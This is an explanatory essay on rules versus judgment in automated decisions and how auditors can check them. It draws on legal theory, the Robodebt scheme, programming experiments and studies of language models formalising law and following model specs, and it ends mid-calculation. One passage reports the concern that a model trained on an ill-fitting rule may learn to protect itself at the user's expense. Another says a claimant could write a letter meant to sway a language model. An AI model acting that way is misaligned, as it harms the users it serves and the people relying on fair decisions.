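An organisation that warns that people will game its system may have other reasons for wanting secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that secrecy can hide bias, carelessness or cost-cutting. The organisation also chooses how easy its system is to game. It could make gaming harder by collecting better evidence or finding a target closer to its real concern, but secrecy may be cheaper.

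The warning is most plausible where the people being examined want to escape notice, as in tax audits and fraud checks. The housing agency is in this position, so it has a reasonable case for hiding some of its rules. The liver transplant service had a much weaker case when Sarah Meredith asked how age affected her score, because she could not change her age in response to the answer.

An auditor can test the claim that disclosure would lead to gaming by asking the organisation which input people would change, how much effort or money that would take, and why the resulting decision would be wrong. If nobody there can answer, fear of gaming is probably not the real reason for the secrecy.

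### Tiered access

An organisation could avoid both full publication and complete secrecy by giving full detail to auditors, reasons to the person affected and a summary to the public. For the housing agency, that might mean the following.

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Version 4, model 12, the training data, all scores and the reason for each threshold, under a confidentiality agreement |
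| The shop worker behind claim 4127 | "You declared $900 and your employer reported $1,050", with instructions for replying and appealing |
| The public | The objective, the target and what it stands for, the list of inputs, the number of reviews and how often they find errors in each group |

The shop worker needs the two earnings figures, because they let her explain that the extra $150 was back pay. She doesn't need the score of 0.34 or the threshold of 0.30, and her letter contains neither. She can't tell from the letter whether the agency reviews people with disabilities too often, so she has to rely on the auditor for that.

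This arrangement also answers part of Nguyen's objection, because the people asking the most detailed questions have the training to understand the answers. But everyone else has to trust the auditor, and the public has little reason to do that if the agency chooses and pays the auditor and decides what to keep secret. Someone outside the agency should approve each secret item, and the file should record why it is secret and when that reason expires.

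The public summary can easily contain too little. Ofqual gave schools its aims in July 2020, but a head teacher could not have predicted from them which students were likely to lose out. A useful summary lets an informed outsider make that prediction, as the patient group did with the liver score.

Two sentences would have explained much of how the exam model set grades: "A school's past results will usually count for more than its teachers' grades. In very small classes, the teachers' grades will stand." Ofqual might have had a reason to withhold them in the spring, when teachers could still have adjusted the grades they submitted. By 27 July, the deadline for submitting grades had passed, and the results were still 17 days away.

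## Hard rules, judgment and cases nobody foresaw

Those two sentences would have shown a head teacher which students the exam model was likely to grade wrongly, but wouldn't have corrected the grades. A student far better than anyone her school has taught before is an edge case, a case that whoever wrote the rule did not foresee or one in which the rule defeats its purpose. Writing a rule precisely doesn't get rid of edge cases, and it can make them worse because the people who apply the rule can't make allowances.

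Lawyers were arguing about rules and judgment long before anyone automated a decision. They call a norm a rule if its drafters settle its content before a case arises, as with a speed limit of 60, and a standard if someone works out its content in the case itself, as with "drive reasonably".

### Guide dogs and pigs

Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they disturb customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which wouldn't disturb anyone. It is also under-inclusive because it lets in pigs and bears, which would also disturb customers. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) uses this ban to illustrate that rules are likely to have both faults because they are generalizations. A minimum driving age of 16 uses age as a proxy for responsible driving, but it excludes some 15-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some adults who don't.

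The restaurant's ban on dogs is only a rule of thumb if the waiter lets the guide dog in because it won't disturb anyone. If he turns it away because it is a dog, he is treating the ban as a reason in itself, even where it doesn't serve its purpose. Schauer calls such a generalization entrenched, and in his account entrenchment makes it a rule. In a middle position, the waiter may make an exception but must first weigh the value of having a rule at all.

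The housing agency faces the same choice over its six-month ban on repeat reviews. Managers wrote the ban to spare people repeated checks on the same facts, but a claimant whom a reviewer cleared in January may take a second job in February. If the software still blocks a review, the agency will probably keep paying the wrong amount until July. If reviewers may ignore the ban whenever its purpose doesn't apply, they will catch the error, but an auditor will have to judge whether the facts had changed before calling a repeat review a breach.

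### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example in this debate is a rule banning vehicles from a park. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used it to argue that rules have a core of plain cases, such as cars and buses, and an edge of uncertain ones, such as bicycles and roller skates. Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), calls this feature of general words their open texture.

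Hart gives two reasons why better drafting can't remove it. People don't know every future combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. For example, a child might arrive at the park in an electric toy car. When the council passed the rule, it decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting people drive through. But nobody had thought of toy cars, so the council never decided whether peace and quiet mattered more than a child's fun. Studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle that question.

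Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the case of some patriots who want to put a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that a truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so Fuller was attacking Hart's core of plain cases. He thought that nobody could tell whether the rule applied without asking what it was for. A longer definition of "vehicle" might settle the case of the toy car, but only a strange definition would leave out the truck.

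Software combines both problems into one that is harder to see. Suppose the council installs an automatic gate, and the programmer codes "vehicle" as anything with a motor and at least three wheels. The gate opens for a motorcycle and stays shut for a woman in an electric wheelchair. A park keeper would have noticed that the wheelchair was a doubtful case and might have stopped to think. The gate's code leaves no case in doubt, because the programmer settled them all in advance, mostly without knowing it. Hart criticised lawyers for settling future questions in advance "but also in the dark" when they deliberately fix on a few features and insist on them whatever the consequences.

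A trained model also returns a score for the wheelchair, using whatever patterns it learned from other cases. A language model instructed to "keep vehicles out" makes a choice more like the park keeper's, but may choose differently next time.

### Paying for precision

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice mainly as a matter of cost. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to investigate and settle the question beforehand, while a standard costs more to apply, because the question has to be settled in each case. A rule is therefore worth more when the same situation comes up often.

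If a rule costs F to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after F/s cases. Suppose the housing agency's clerks now judge for themselves whether a claimant's earnings look inconsistent. An exact definition would take $60,000 of staff time to develop and save $8 a claim, so it would pay for itself after 7,500 claims, less than a month's work. If the definition also gets one more claim in 100 wrong than the clerks do, at $400 a mistake, the saving falls to $4 a claim. The definition would then take 15,000 claims, or about six weeks, to pay for itself, and would still be worth writing. But suppose ten claimants a year receive part of their wages in farm produce. A rule for valuing the produce that costs $5,000 and saves $50 a claim would take ten years to pay for itself, so the agency should let a clerk decide those claims.

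Kaplow also distinguishes when someone settles a norm's content from how detailed that content is, two questions that people tend to confuse. A clerk who applies the standard "looks inconsistent" by glancing at one number will make crude decisions. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters have the resources to make it. Many people who complain that rules are rigid are objecting to a particular rule that is too simple.

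Adding detail is the obvious remedy, but it affects a rule's other qualities, as Diver (1983) shows in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. Diver wants a rule to be transparent (its words have the same clear meaning for everyone in its audience), accessible (people can apply it without too much effort) and congruent (it produces the results its writers wanted). His example is a rule for retiring airline pilots when the risk of keeping them outweighs the cost of replacing them.

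| Version of the rule | What is good about it | What is bad about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after their 60th birthday | Everyone understands it and can apply it at once | It grounds many pilots who should keep flying, and may miss some who shouldn't |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | It is short and close to the purpose | People disagree about what is unreasonable |
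| Nobody may fly who falls into a listed combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | It is objective and may be accurate | It is laborious to apply |

Trying to fix one version brings back the faults of another. Suppose the airline regulator keeps the age limit but exempts very fit pilots. If it exempts the "reasonably healthy", people will disagree about who qualifies. If it exempts anyone who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, everyone will agree on who qualifies, but the test has little to do with flying. If it uses medical tables, it is back to the third version.

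Diver suggests measuring these qualities by giving a sample of readers some invented cases. The share of cases on which the readers agree with one another measures transparency, the share on which they agree with the rule's author measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Diver considers these measures expensive and imperfect, but they are useful for thinking about audits. An explicit rule, in the auditor's sense, would do well on transparency, though readers who agree on every case may still decide them all differently from the rule's author.

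### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, and its central rule was simple enough to check with a calculator. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Software averaged a person's income from tax records over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with the income the person had reported at the time. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person was given a debt unless they could explain the difference.

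Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She loses her job, claims benefits from January to June, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The software divides that by 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each one, including those in which she had no pay. If the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

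Averaging could also miss real errors. If the same woman had claimed all year and reported A$1,000 every fortnight, her reports would have matched the average, but all 26 of her payments would have been wrong. She would have received A$50 too much in each fortnight she worked and A$450 too little in each fortnight she didn't.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits don't have them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of ‘income averaging’ lacked basic common sense* singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that government departments already held data contradicting the assumption of stable incomes. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), summarising an earlier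 settlement, concluded that the problem should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. Robodebt's rule therefore defeated its purpose in edge cases that officials could have foreseen.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, by the court's figures. Carney, citing the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, gives a higher count of 526,000 people and 794,000 debts. The government eventually admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging alone. Carney explains that the scheme used average income where the law required actual income for each fortnight, and made people disprove debts that the government had no real evidence for.

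The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Evidence from the commission helped to reopen the class action. In 2021 the court had approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds. In June 2026 it set those orders aside and approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation, which also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness after the death of someone in the class action.

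### An exact rule that was illegal

Robodebt's averaging rule would have scored very well on two of Diver's qualities. It was clear, because any two officials would have calculated the same figure, and accessible, because the calculation took one division. The law's own rule, which used actual earnings in each fortnight, was just as clear and fitted its purpose much better, but officials needed payslips or bank statements to apply it. The government gave up congruence to get accessibility. A conformance audit that checked the software against the averaging rule could have passed every debt the rule produced.

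The rule's exactness did help people to challenge it. Terry Carney, who wrote the 2026 article, was then a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. In March 2017 he ruled that raising debts by averaging was unlawful, and he later called it "a simple issue" in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Because the fault was in the method, his reasoning applied to every debt raised the same way. The 2021 court orders could likewise describe the invalid debts in one sentence, as those that relied solely on averaging, without other evidence that the person had earned a constant amount. If thousands of officials had each guessed at people's incomes instead, every debt might have needed its own hearing.

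Nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on this for more than two years, despite numerous tribunal decisions like Carney's and legal advice that averaging was unlawful. Because the rule was explicit, people could prove it was wrong, but the government could still ignore them. The software didn't slow the scheme either, because its coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid".

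Several of the commission's 57 recommendations would make such a failure easier to catch. It wanted the government to open business rules and algorithms to independent experts, to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and to publish important tribunal decisions on benefits. It also wanted officials to document the basis for the assumptions behind schemes like this one. That last recommendation may be the most useful to an auditor, because "Income ÷ 26" looks harmless in a specification until someone writes down the assumption behind it, that people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight.

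Carney thinks the reforms since then have restored ways for individuals to correct errors but done too little about harm on this scale. His doubt seems justified, because individuals were already winning their cases in 2017.

### Listing the exceptions

An organisation that wants to keep a hard rule can list exceptions to it, and an auditor can test those exceptions just like the rule itself. At the housing agency, version 5 could have the software ignore back pay for earlier months, to prevent reviews like the one faced by the shop worker behind claim 4127. But the payroll feed shows only the month's total, so the software couldn't identify back pay and would never apply the exception, however explicit it was.

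Exceptions can also combine. Ten yes-or-no exceptions create 1,024 possible combinations, and the people who wrote the rules will have thought about very few of them. An auditor who tests each exception separately could miss a claimant who qualifies for two that require opposite decisions.

Robodebt had exceptions for vulnerable people, who were supposed to stay out of the scheme or get extra help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how staff applied the markers for these people inconsistently, and how the markers often lapsed from their files. The commission recommended that the benefits agency document who is exempt, write the exemption mechanism into the technical specification where possible, and stop markers from expiring automatically. An auditor therefore has to check how markers are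 added and removed, as well as how the software handles them.

### Letting a person override the result

A list covers only cases that somebody has thought of. An override, a person's power to replace the system's decision in a particular case, can cover the rest. Overrides mattered in the Austrian case, where the court ruled for AMS after examining advisers' power to correct the system's result.

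If reviewers at the housing agency override 40 of March's 480 referrals, the auditor can't judge those 40 decisions just by checking them against the threshold. The auditor can still check that each override has a written reason and came from someone authorized to make it. If one reviewer made 30 of the 40, she may handle the most unusual claims, or she may be applying her own policy. The log doesn't record overrides that should have happened but didn't, so the auditor also needs to draw a sample from the other 440 referrals and ask an experienced reviewer to re-examine it.

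An agency may want to allow overrides in one direction only. Schauer observes that an official who narrows a no-dogs rule by admitting a guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends it to pigs. Similarly, the power to cancel a review is smaller than the power to order one for a claim that scored 0.10. But Schauer warns that this depends on which mistakes people fear more. If the agency underpays claimants, a cancelled review could leave someone without money she is owed.

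Australia is now arguing about a much larger system. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that the government plans to use I-CAN, a questionnaire-based tool, in setting disability funding for 800,000 people. An independent researcher's submission to the Senate and an anonymous tip both suggest that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool, which the government calls the gold standard.

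With a tool like this, a promise that "a person makes the final decision" means little unless it specifies what that person can change. An assessor might be able to change the answers entered into the tool, the level of need it calculates, or the resulting budget. If she can change only the answers, she can correct a wrong fact, but when every fact is right and the formula still produces an absurd budget, she can fix it only by entering a false answer. The answers and the budget on file would then match, so an auditor comparing them would find nothing wrong.

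Auditors also need a validation study to judge how often an office should change the tool's results. If a study had shown that the tool gets the level of need badly wrong for one person in 20, an auditor would be suspicious of an office that changed only one result in 1,000. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether the office is careless or the tool is excellent.

### Referring uncertain cases

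Assessors can't examine every case closely, so many organisations have software decide the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to people. Deng's fraud scheme and Chandrasekaran's text classifier both work roughly this way. This method can miss unforeseen cases because they may not look uncertain. A model trained on ordinary claims can give a very confident score to a claim unlike any it has processed before. Robodebt's averages showed no uncertainty, since A$26,000 divided by 26 is exactly A$1,000.

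A better trigger would respond to signs that the rule's assumptions have failed. Robodebt could have referred anyone who reported earnings in some fortnights and none in others, because that pattern is evidence against a steady income. The housing agency could refer claims whose rent or household size lies outside the range in the training data. An auditor can check such a trigger if the specification includes it as a policy parameter, but must also look for unusual cases that didn't set it off. If one in 200 unreferred claims is of a kind nobody foresaw, a random sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of containing at least one.

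It also matters who receives the referral. Robodebt referred its doubtful cases to the people it suspected of owing money. In LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, Joel Townsend describes this as shifting the burden of proof from the benefits agency to recipients. The agency spared its staff the work of finding payslips and treated a recipient's failure to reply as an answer.

### Keeping the system to a narrow job

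An organisation can stop the system from attempting most strange cases instead of finding ways to handle them. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

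This is the easiest of the four arrangements to audit. Any prescription for a drug that isn't on the list is a breach, and so is any prescription for patient 60 without a physician's approval. The auditor doesn't need to understand how the software recognises acne. The short list also limits the damage from a mistake, since a cream for the wrong rash is usually less dangerous than the wrong tablets.

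Even a narrow scope requires a judgment about which patients fall within it. "Acne" has an open texture too, and the system may accept a patient with a different skin condition that resembles it. Staged review could catch such cases if they are common. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below 3%, and after 500 without a mistake it is probably below about 0.6%. (Both figures use 95% confidence and assume that later patients resemble earlier ones.) A condition that affects one patient in 5,000 could easily not appear until the physician is checking only a sample.

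The drawback of this arrangement is that patients who need anything else have to see a doctor. A prescribing pilot can turn them away because doctors are still available. A benefits agency can't serve only people with steady jobs, so it would have to keep enough staff to handle everyone the software excludes.

### What AI developers say about rules

The companies that build language models face an extreme version of this problem, because people ask their models about almost anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its view in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. It also acknowledges that rules don't cover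 every situation, and that following them rigidly can produce bad results where doing so doesn't serve their goal.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, with a few hard constraints a model should never break. It thinks rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people would exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Hart had reached a similar view of human law. For him, a fixed rule against killing works because very few circumstances outweigh it, while "take due care" has to stay a standard because the right precautions vary so much.

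Anthropic's other reason, which has no close equivalent in Hart or Diver, is that training a model on a narrow rule may change its behaviour elsewhere. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when that won't help, the model may learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. Askell and colleagues present this as their current understanding rather than a settled result. If this is right, a badly fitting rule could do harm in cases it doesn't cover, and an auditor who tested only compliance with the rule would miss that harm.

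OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a similar mixture in the company's public document on model behaviour. The Spec has hard rules that users can't override, defaults that they can, and lists of considerations for grey areas, with worked examples near the difficult boundaries. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model needs more than the instruction to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what that means and intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values. With only that instruction, people would also have nothing specific to debate, and the model would end up making the decisions.

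OpenAI moved further towards judgment in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. The Model Spec still keeps firm boundaries and human oversight.

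Both companies therefore keep exact rules for a few serious matters and rely on judgment for most of the rest. Anthropic concedes that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. An auditor can tell from a single case whether a system broke a hard constraint, but assessing a value such as care requires several competent people to look at the same answers and see whether they agree.

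A housing agency shouldn't simply copy this balance, because the developers are writing for millions of unrelated requests and the agency has one recurring task. Benefit decisions call for rules under Anthropic's own criteria, because mistakes can leave people without rent money and a claimant could write a letter designed to sway a language model. The agency might sensibly let such a model judge whether a claim is unusual enough for a person to examine, but not let it lower a payment.

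### Would automation end the choice?

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will make this debate obsolete. Legislators would set a general goal, and software would turn it into an exact instruction for each situation, which they call a microdirective. For example, a driver's dashboard would show a speed limit of 41 for a particular bend in the rain, replacing both a fixed limit of 60 and a general duty to drive reasonably. She would have the certainty of a rule and a limit that fits her situation as well as a standard could.

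Part of this is plausible. Diver's table of pilots' ages, blood pressures and flying hours was impractical in 1983 because somebody had to look everything up, which a computer can now do instantly. In Kaplow's terms, software makes detailed rules much cheaper to apply. If the Australian tax office had held everyone's earnings for each fortnight, a program could have followed the law exactly, at little more expense than averaging.

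But it would have needed those records. Automation makes calculation much easier but does far less to make information easier to gather, so an organisation may be tempted to build its rule around whatever data it already has. Robodebt shows that a government with computers may still choose a crude rule. This doesn't refute Casey and Niblett, who have accurate predictions in mind rather than crude averages.

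Hart's two reasons for open texture, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim, suggest a deeper limit on what software can decide. Better prediction can reduce ignorance of fact, such as how cars behave on a wet bend, but it can't supply an aim that people haven't settled. The speed limit of 41 is correct only at some rate of exchange between minutes saved and injuries risked, and that rate is a policy parameter. If legislators valued the minutes more highly, the speed limit might be 46. Similarly, no amount of data about toy cars would let the park gate determine whether the council prefers quiet or children's fun.

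Under microdirectives, an auditor could easily check that the driver stayed below 41, but would need the model, the weather data and the exchange rate to check that 41 was the right number. With millions of instructions a day, no one could read each one, so the auditor would have to compare results, such as injuries and journey times, with a goal that legislators had stated precisely enough to test.

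The developers' own documents may be the strongest evidence so far against the prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the world's most capable models, and both still decide subject by subject whether to write a firm rule or leave room for judgment.

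## How one written rule yields different systems

Even a firm rule leaves choices to whoever programs it. A speed limit should be the easiest rule to program, because the software only has to compare two numbers, the limit and the driver's speed.

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed during one hour-long commute, added a file of speed limits for the route, and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs' results for this single drive ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

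The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks for the work, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They didn't all have the same instructions. The researchers asked one group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave a second group a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and explained the specification aloud to a third group. Some students, especially in the first group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Part of the spread may come from the different instructions, but the researchers also blamed assumptions that the programmers had to make.

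To see how much those assumptions matter, suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second in a 30 mph zone and gets 29, 31, 32, 30, 31, 33, 36, 34 and 29.

| When the program issues a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| For each reading above 30 | 6 |
| For each unbroken spell above 30 | 2 |
| For each unbroken spell more than 5 mph above 30 | 1 |
| For each unbroken spell more than 10 mph above 30 | 0 |

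All four programs enforce a limit of 30. A driver who was slightly over it for a third of an hour's drive would get 1,200 tickets from the first program and possibly none from the last. The people who wrote speeding laws had little reason to say how to count violations, because an officer with a speed gun measures a car once or twice and usually ignores a small excess. Some tolerance was reasonable in the experiment too, because the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

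Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) recounts that the researchers afterwards asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

An authority can make some of these choices openly. In 2025 San Francisco's new speed cameras issued warnings to people driving at least 11 mph over the limit, according to CalBike's *Automated Speed Enforcement Cameras Show Prevalence of Speeding* (2025). That threshold is a policy parameter people can dispute, whereas they had no single number to dispute when officers decided for themselves how much speeding to ignore.

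The housing agency's hand-written rule also leaves a choice to the programmer. A claim goes to review if declared and recorded earnings differ by more than 10%, but the 10% could be of either figure. If a claimant declares $900 and the employer reports $1,000, the difference is 11.1% of the declared amount and exactly 10% of the recorded amount. The claim would therefore go to review only if the programmer used the declared amount.

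### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy law

Speeding software has to count events, and the law may never have explained how to count them. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave people a more ordinary task, turning a few lines of law into an online form that gives advice. The lines, from the US Bankruptcy Code, listed debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel. These include child support, alimony, debts from fraud, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship".

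The study's 25 participants were 19 computer scientists (students or recent graduates) and six law students. They formed 15 teams: five computer scientists working alone, four pairs of computer scientists, and six pairs with one person from each field. Each team had up to five hours and could search the internet. The researchers recorded the participants' screens and conversations, then tested each finished tool on imaginary debtors.

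Courts agree that each type of debt must be considered separately. Suppose someone filing for bankruptcy owes money for a fraud and also has a student loan. The fraud debt remains after bankruptcy, but the loan might be discharged if repaying it would cause undue hardship. Only two of the 15 tools handled combinations like this correctly. Some stopped asking questions once the user reported one kind of debt, so this person would not have learned that the loan might be discharged.

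Several teams misread the law as letting people escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text meant.

Adding a law student didn't solve the problem. Five of the six teams with a law student built a faulty tool, compared with eight of the nine teams without one. The law students generally understood the statute, but they passed it on as an outline or flowchart that often failed to cover people with several debts. Their partners then treated the outline as final. When one law student noticed that a tool skipped a question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and the team left the tool unchanged. A tool could pass a conformance audit against such an outline and still give the wrong legal advice.

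The one mixed team that succeeded spent much more time explaining things to each other. The law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code.

The phrase "undue hardship" caused a different kind of error. Of the nine teams without a lawyer, six copied the phrase into the form and left users to decide whether it applied to them. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. The ninth left out the exception, so everyone who used its tool read that bankruptcy could never cancel a student loan.

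All the mixed teams realised that the phrase was ambiguous, and five of them made it stricter than the courts do because they thought a computer needed a sharp boundary. Many of the law students replaced the courts' "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people above that line. Another team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities. Courts allow debtors a little more comfort than that, such as a television or a pet. Making the term explicit changed the policy, always to the debtor's disadvantage, and nobody with authority over bankruptcy approved the change.

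The participants were mostly students working for a few hours, so their error rate is weak evidence about a tax-software company that has refined its product for decades. Escher and colleagues compare the setting to a hackathon or a small non-profit project. Six mixed teams are also too few to rule out that lawyers help somewhat. Still, it is worrying that 15 of the 19 computer scientists, though none of the law students, said court clerks could record the tool's answer as the official outcome of a case.

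### Finding the cases where two versions disagree

Escher and colleagues had to invent debtors to expose the errors, whereas Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used a program to search for revealing cases. They asked nine language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a formal version, a tree of yes-or-no conditions joined by logical operators such as AND and OR. This produced 90 versions, with 36 pairs to compare for each provision and 360 pairs in all.

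Another run of a language model matched conditions that meant the same thing in different versions. A SAT solver, which searches for combinations of true and false values that satisfy a formula, then found every combination of the shared conditions for which two versions gave different answers.

One of the provisions was Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI. Among them are systems that use biometric data, such as the shape of a face, to infer someone's race. The article has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement, and people disagree about how the two fit together. In simplified form, let R mean that a system infers race from biometric data, L that it does so for law enforcement, and A that the data were lawfully acquired. The two readings are:

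Version 1: prohibited = R AND NOT L

Version 2: prohibited = R AND NOT (L AND A)

The first version exempts any use in law enforcement. The second exempts such use only if the data was lawfully acquired. If R is false, neither version prohibits the system. If R is true, there are four possibilities.

| Law enforcement (L) | Lawfully acquired data (A) | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Prohibited | Prohibited |
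| No | Yes | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Yes | No | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |

The versions disagree only in the third row. A person could find that row by hand, but real provisions have many more conditions, so the solver reports the shortest combination of facts that guarantees a disagreement (a prime implicant). In this example, that combination is "R, L and not A". If both versions had another 20 conditions that made no difference, this pattern would cover more than a million combinations.

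Vernie and Grabmair grouped the disagreements by source, picked the simplest example from each group, and had a language model turn it into a short story for a lawyer to judge. This left 148 cases across the ten provisions. In the case for Article 5, an invented company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. The versions by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibited the system, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allowed it. The ninth model's version didn't contain this choice. The European Commission's guidelines and AlgorithmWatch also disagree about how to interpret the exception, so the even split reflects a real dispute about the text.

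Other disagreements were plain mistakes. EU consumer law gives customers special protection from contract terms they had no chance to negotiate. In one story, a gym manager improvises a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries and can't prove that the customer negotiated it. Kimi's version also required the clause to have been written in advance, so it found the clause fair. Vernie and Grabmair explain that this was wrong because the lack of proof was enough for the protection to apply.

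In 56 of the 360 pairs, the two versions had too little in common for a useful comparison. In roughly half of the remaining 304, the versions were logically equivalent, and in the rest they disagreed on at least one combination of facts. Versions that disagreed could look very similar, so an auditor who reads them side by side may miss the difference.

These results probably overstate how often careful lawyers would disagree, because each model was given only the text of one article. A lawyer would also consult definitions elsewhere in the law, official guidelines and past cases. The method can also miss errors, since two versions with the same mistake agree. In the gym case, GLM's version gave the right answer even though it contained one of the same misreadings of the law as Kimi's version.

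A programmer's comments may not match what the code does. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but contained the wrong rule. In one of them, a comment described the correct result, but the code beside it did something else. Such a small test of an old model is weak evidence about today's error rates, but it is a good reason to test what code does.

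### Three judges of one specification

In those studies, people or models turned a text into fixed conditions. A developer can also train a language model on a long written specification, which the model then applies to each request. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which such specifications give unclear guidance.

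Researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write more than 410,000 requests that set two of these values against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. A model can either do exactly what the user asked or protect the company from a bad decision.

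Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow its Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues had three other language models judge whether the answers complied with it, and took the majority verdict. In a random sample of the requests, the share on which all five models passed was 76.1%. On requests where the five disagreed strongly, this share fell to 17.9%, and the share on which all five failed rose from 1.1% to 5.1%.

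If five very different answers all break a specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting instructions in the Spec when they read individual cases. For example, it included an instruction to assume that users have good intentions and a restriction on dangerous information, and both could apply to a request from someone who might be a researcher. However, some of these requests may just have been difficult, and all five models may have missed an acceptable answer.

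The models used as judges also differed in how they classified answers. Each received the whole Model Spec, a request and an answer, and classified the answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Of the same 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet classified 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. An auditor using Claude would have reported about 630 more problems than one using o3.

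Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers, so the researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much better several judges agree than they would by chance. On average, two of these judges agreed about 72.3% of the time. They flagged 40% of answers on average and passed 60%, so two judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 0.40² + 0.60² = 52% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

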